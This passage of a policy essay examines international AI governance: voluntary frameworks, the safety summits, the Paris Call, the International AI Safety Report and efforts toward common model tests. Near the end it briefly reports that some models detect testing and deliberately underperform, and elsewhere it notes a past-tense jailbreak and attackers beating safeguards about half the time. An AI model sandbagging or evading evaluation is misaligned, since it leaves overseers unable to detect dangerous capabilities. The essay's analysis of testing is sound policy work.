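The framework does save companies some repeated work. Ségerie and Salter's *Bridging frameworks*, published by the OECD, describes how the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the framework with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. EU requirements covered the subject of 80% of the Hiroshima questions, and 58% of those questions aligned strongly or partly with the EU's, or about 46% of the whole questionnaire. The saving they describe is mostly for companies that have already complied with EU law and can reuse their evidence in a voluntary report.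 It would be more valuable for Tiedrich's purposes if regulators accepted material from the voluntary report as evidence of compliance with the law.

### Whether voluntary rules are enough

In July 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* argued that a standard with voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion". The article was responding to AI executives who had proposed a standards body at the G7 summit in June, not to Tiedrich. It urged governments to accept the offer only if government and civil society take part and the result is enforceable. Tiedrich already favours including government and civil society.

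Brookings cites two financial bodies as examples of enforcement. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering risk being blacklisted, and national regulators enforce the Basel Committee's capital rules for banks. Both examples resemble Tiedrich's approach because neither body can legislate. An international group writes the standard and national authorities give it force. But Tiedrich proposes no consequence, such as a blacklist, for countries that leave AI tests voluntary.

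Soft law has some force. The Federation of American Scientists observes that companies have less reason to fight rules they helped write, and that reputation and public scrutiny put some pressure on them to follow through. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce presents its reporting as good for business. Governments could add to the pressure on companies through their purchasing. Tiedrich and Avdulla suggest that standard contract terms could support public procurement policies. A government could also buy AI only from companies that had filed a Hiroshima report.

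The objection is weak against the contract project, since few people want to compel a charity or a company to share its data. It is much stronger for the safety of advanced models, where the companies that don't take part may be the ones regulators most need to hear from. Tiedrich can accept this because she wants hard law as well as soft law, but she doesn't say when a government should decide that a voluntary scheme has failed and make it compulsory.

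### Missing countries and unread reports

China is the most important country missing from GPAI. The consensus rule makes its admission unlikely, because any member could block it. A company can therefore use GPAI's work to connect European and Japanese rules but will get less help with Chinese ones. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* acknowledges that the UN can bring more countries together, but argues that it should work alongside the smaller groups and not displace them.

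Expert bodies can also add to the problem they are trying to solve by issuing new codes. Faveri and colleagues cite datasets of more than 600 soft-law programmes and 1,400 standards related to AI, and they write that the number of competing soft laws has created significant compliance burdens. A new code helps only if companies can use it in place of something else or a regulator accepts it.

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system much as the OECD does, so soft law now helps determine which products a binding law covers. GPAI's contract terms have had no comparable success. This difference supports Brookings' view that expert groups need a clear task and direct access to the governments that might use their work.

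Kerry and colleagues make the best case for keeping many bodies anyway. They compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route traffic around a failure. The G7 can move quickly because its members are few and fairly like-minded, and the OECD can then develop an idea and take it to more countries. The Hiroshima code followed this path and gained the support of about 50 governments outside the G7. Some efforts will duplicate others, but Kerry and colleagues treat the overlap as a set of natural experiments, in which some projects succeed and others fail. GPAI's history fits this argument, because its members and experts could move to the OECD when its structure proved weak.

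The network also partly addresses China's absence, because China belongs to the main international committee on AI standards. That committee has members from 59 countries, more than the OECD or GPAI. But Kerry and colleagues, who compare the network to the internet, acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to the internet after it was already in use. A company facing several overlapping questionnaires also needs someone to decide which ones it can stop answering, and a network without a centre has nobody to do that.

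## Safety summits, shared science and common tests

China doesn't belong to GPAI, but it attended the first safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A year later Tiedrich told the World Policy Conference that China's presence alongside Western countries made the summits "another basis of collaboration". She also mentioned the new national safety institutes and a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which was meant to build "some consensus around the science". The institutes and the report have mattered more to her argument than the declarations governments sign at the summits.

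### From Bletchley Park to the Paris Call

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to publish documents explaining how they would manage serious risks from their most capable models. Governments found it harder to agree, and the United States and Britain didn't sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025 (Tech.co, *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios (2025).

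The United States and China endorsed the final declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration and that it contained no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal, later gave a total of 91. By the summer, Brookings described a widening divide between the United States and China, with China building up a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

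The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, comes closest to what Tiedrich wants. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards and test methods. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository of testing material.

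Six governments signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

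The United States didn't sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety centre CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

This record is discouraging for anyone who hopes the United States and China will accept the same tests. Both countries endorsed a declaration with no specific requirements but did not sign the one that promises common standards, though possibly not because of the standards. Common tests could still apply to many of the leading American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the second declaration even though the US government did not.

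### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The scientific report that governments agreed to at Bletchley Park has lasted better. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and two shorter updates followed that autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, where Tiedrich was due to join a panel launching it.

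A team of more than 30 people writes the report under Bengio. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the senior advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The company reviewers come from firms including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to use. As a senior adviser, Tiedrich can therefore criticise a draft but can't decide what goes into it.

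The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the expert panel gives technical feedback without endorsing any regulatory approach. This probably helps governments with incompatible policies take part. China and the EU can both nominate an expert without accepting each other's laws. It also fits Tiedrich's view that each country should choose its own rules, since governments can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Her own recommendations are separate from the report, and the other contributors don't have to agree with them.

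The 2026 panel list names 29 countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on the list. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. American researchers still took part in large numbers, and two of Tiedrich's fellow senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the report connects scientists in both countries even though the US government no longer backs it.

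The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. It concentrates on risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered.

### What present tests miss

The finding Tiedrich uses most is the evaluation gap, which means that a system's results on tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. One of several reasons Bengio and colleagues give is that some benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, don't measure the skill they are supposed to. For example, a model can get an inflated score on a multiple-choice exam by using a shortcut to find the right answer.

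A benchmark can also miss a fault that appears only in conversation. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models retrained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. No set of tests can cover everything people will try, either. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

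These weaknesses contribute to what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, it may lock in ineffective or harmful rules. If it waits for firm evidence, people may suffer harms it could have prevented. Tiedrich argues in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that better tests would ease the dilemma by giving policymakers the confidence to decide sooner. That seems right for risks that somebody knows how to test for. Better tests help less with effects such as those on employment, which depend on how millions of people use AI.

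### Different laws with the same tests

Tiedrich's second reason to work on tests is that common tests could lower the cost of operating across borders, even if only some countries require them.

Some invented figures show how this might work. Suppose that a company wants to sell an AI system in three countries and that a full test costs 100 in each. If the countries agree on a shared core costing 70, each adds a local part costing 30:

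| Cost of | Three separate tests | Shared core and local parts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 0 | 70 |
| Country A | 100 | 30 |
| Country B | 100 | 30 |
| Country C | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 300 | 160 |

The totals are the same whether or not the law requires the tests. But if testing is voluntary in country C, a company that has already tested for A and B would have to pay another 100 to test for C under the separate system, and may well decide not to. With a shared core, it would pay only 30. Standardisation could therefore make voluntary testing more common, a benefit that Tiedrich doesn't claim.

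But the saving depends on how much the countries cooperate. If each regulator reruns the core itself, the total returns to 300. If the countries can agree on only 20 of the 100, the total is 260. The figures also leave out what governments spend on reaching agreement.

Standardising a test doesn't make it a good one. If ten countries adopt the same flawed multiple-choice exam, companies will save money, but all ten governments will rely on the same wrong result. Tiedrich asks for tests that are "reliable and standardised", but the savings come only from standardisation, so companies could be satisfied well before the evaluation gap closes.

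### What the safety institutes have tried

The safety institutes have been working towards common tests since 2024, when ten of them formed an international network. NIST said the network was meant to harmonise approaches and reduce duplicated work, and the members wrote of "interoperable principles and best practices" in their mission statement. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still has ten members, including Britain and the United States, according to MLex.

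Its third joint exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States is the only member not listed.

Tiedrich cites a smaller exercise by South Korea and Singapore but doesn't discuss its results, which show how hard it is to make two tests the same. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the two countries' institutes gave three models the same 11 scenarios, such as handling a refund or setting up accounts for a new employee. Each institute ran each scenario ten times per model and checked whether the agent did the job correctly without leaking data.

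The best model was fully correct and fully safe about 40% of the time in Singapore's runs and 8% of the time in Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups, including the software that lets a model plan its steps and use tools. They agreed on which model was best and which was worst. Their results were closer on individual safety conditions, of which the best model met 84% in Singapore's runs and 79% in Korea's.

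A customer choosing between products may need only a ranking, but a regulator usually needs a pass mark. If a hypothetical law required fully correct and safe behaviour in a quarter of runs, the best model would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea. A common test therefore has to specify the set-up as well as the scenarios. The institutes had deliberately accepted some technical differences to learn how much such choices matter, so the gap is more a useful finding than a failure.

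### The five steps

Tiedrich's roadmap is a list of what governments, companies and others should do next. Each step already has some practical work behind it:

1. Balance standard tests with local ones. Languages, norms and uses differ between countries. In a 2026 challenge that Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises, participants from 14 countries tested AI apps for data leaks in English and regional languages and found that protection across languages was inadequate. An English-only test could have missed this.
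2. Test throughout a system's life. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Safeguards need repeated testing too. In Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, the success rate for skilled attackers with ten attempts was still about half.
3. Build a body of qualified examiners. They would need ways to explain results to businesses and the public while protecting companies' secrets, and Tiedrich suggests learning from assurance in financial services. The Korea–Singapore tests show why people are still necessary. An AI model graded the runs, and when staff rechecked a tenth of them, they disagreed with 18% of its safety judgments.
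4. Fit the tests to each actor and use. A company that builds a language model should run different tests from a shop that uses it to answer customers. In the Korea–Singapore scenarios, some agents had to follow an employer's own data-sharing policy, which the developer of the underlying model couldn't have checked in advance.
5. Develop the tests with worldwide input. Tiedrich wants a multistakeholder process that builds on existing work such as the Hiroshima reports. Her example is NIST's "Zero Draft" project, in which the agency prepares an early text with public comments and offers it to standards bodies to save them time. Whoever writes the first draft tends to shape the final one, so foreign input is worth most at that stage.

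Some of these steps conflict with the cost argument. Each test in a regional language or for a particular use reduces the proportion of testing that countries can share. Tiedrich asks for a balance between local and shared testing but doesn't say how much of a test countries should share, and the saving depends mainly on that.

### Where common tests could fall short

Even with a shared test, somebody has to decide what score is acceptable. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that regulators have mostly avoided doing so. The EU's AI Act requires "standardised protocols and tools" for evaluating certain general-purpose models, and NIST's framework calls for documented tests and metrics, but neither defines a sufficient result.

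Tiedrich could reply that she wants exactly this division of labour, in which countries share measurements and set their own pass marks. Two governments that disagree would at least know by how much. This is a good answer on the cost of testing, but it is less help to a company whose model passes in one country and fails in another, because changing the model may cost far more than testing it.

More seriously, models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that some models have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous capability before release.

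Standardisation could make this worse, since developers will become familiar with a test that many countries use, and it may end up in training data. The Paris Call's public repository would add to the risk if it included the questions. Testers can publish their methods and scoring rules but keep the questions secret and change them often.

They can also make the tests more realistic. The Korean and Singaporean institutes replaced giveaways such as "example.com" email addresses, which had led agents in an earlier exercise to assume that the situation was fake. But the added realism introduced new errors, because the AI model that played the customer sometimes invented details of the task. Until testers can rule out that a model recognizes it is being tested, a dangerous result will be better evidence than a reassuring one. That is a strong reason to follow Tiedrich's second step and continue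 monitoring after release.

Standards may also arrive too late. The European standards bodies missed both their deadlines for the AI Act. El Filali and Bedar observe that new models now exhaust a benchmark in months, whereas older benchmarks lasted for years. The best response is to standardise what changes slowly, such as how many times to repeat a test, how to describe the set-up and how to check an automated grader. The test questions can then change with each generation of models. A Zero Draft can speed up the start of this work, but the members of a standards body still have to agree on the final text.

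Companies control much of what outsiders can test. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and keep much of their information about training data and safety problems private. In the Paris Call, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which leaves them wide discretion. The American testing agreements are also voluntary.

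If the EU used hard law to compel a developer to submit a model to a common test, countries without that power could use the results, as long as confidentiality rules allowed the EU to share them. A country that prefers voluntary testing would then have a reason to welcome compulsory testing elsewhere. But the EU's leverage comes largely from access to its market, so a developer could avoid the test by not selling the model there or by keeping it for internal use.
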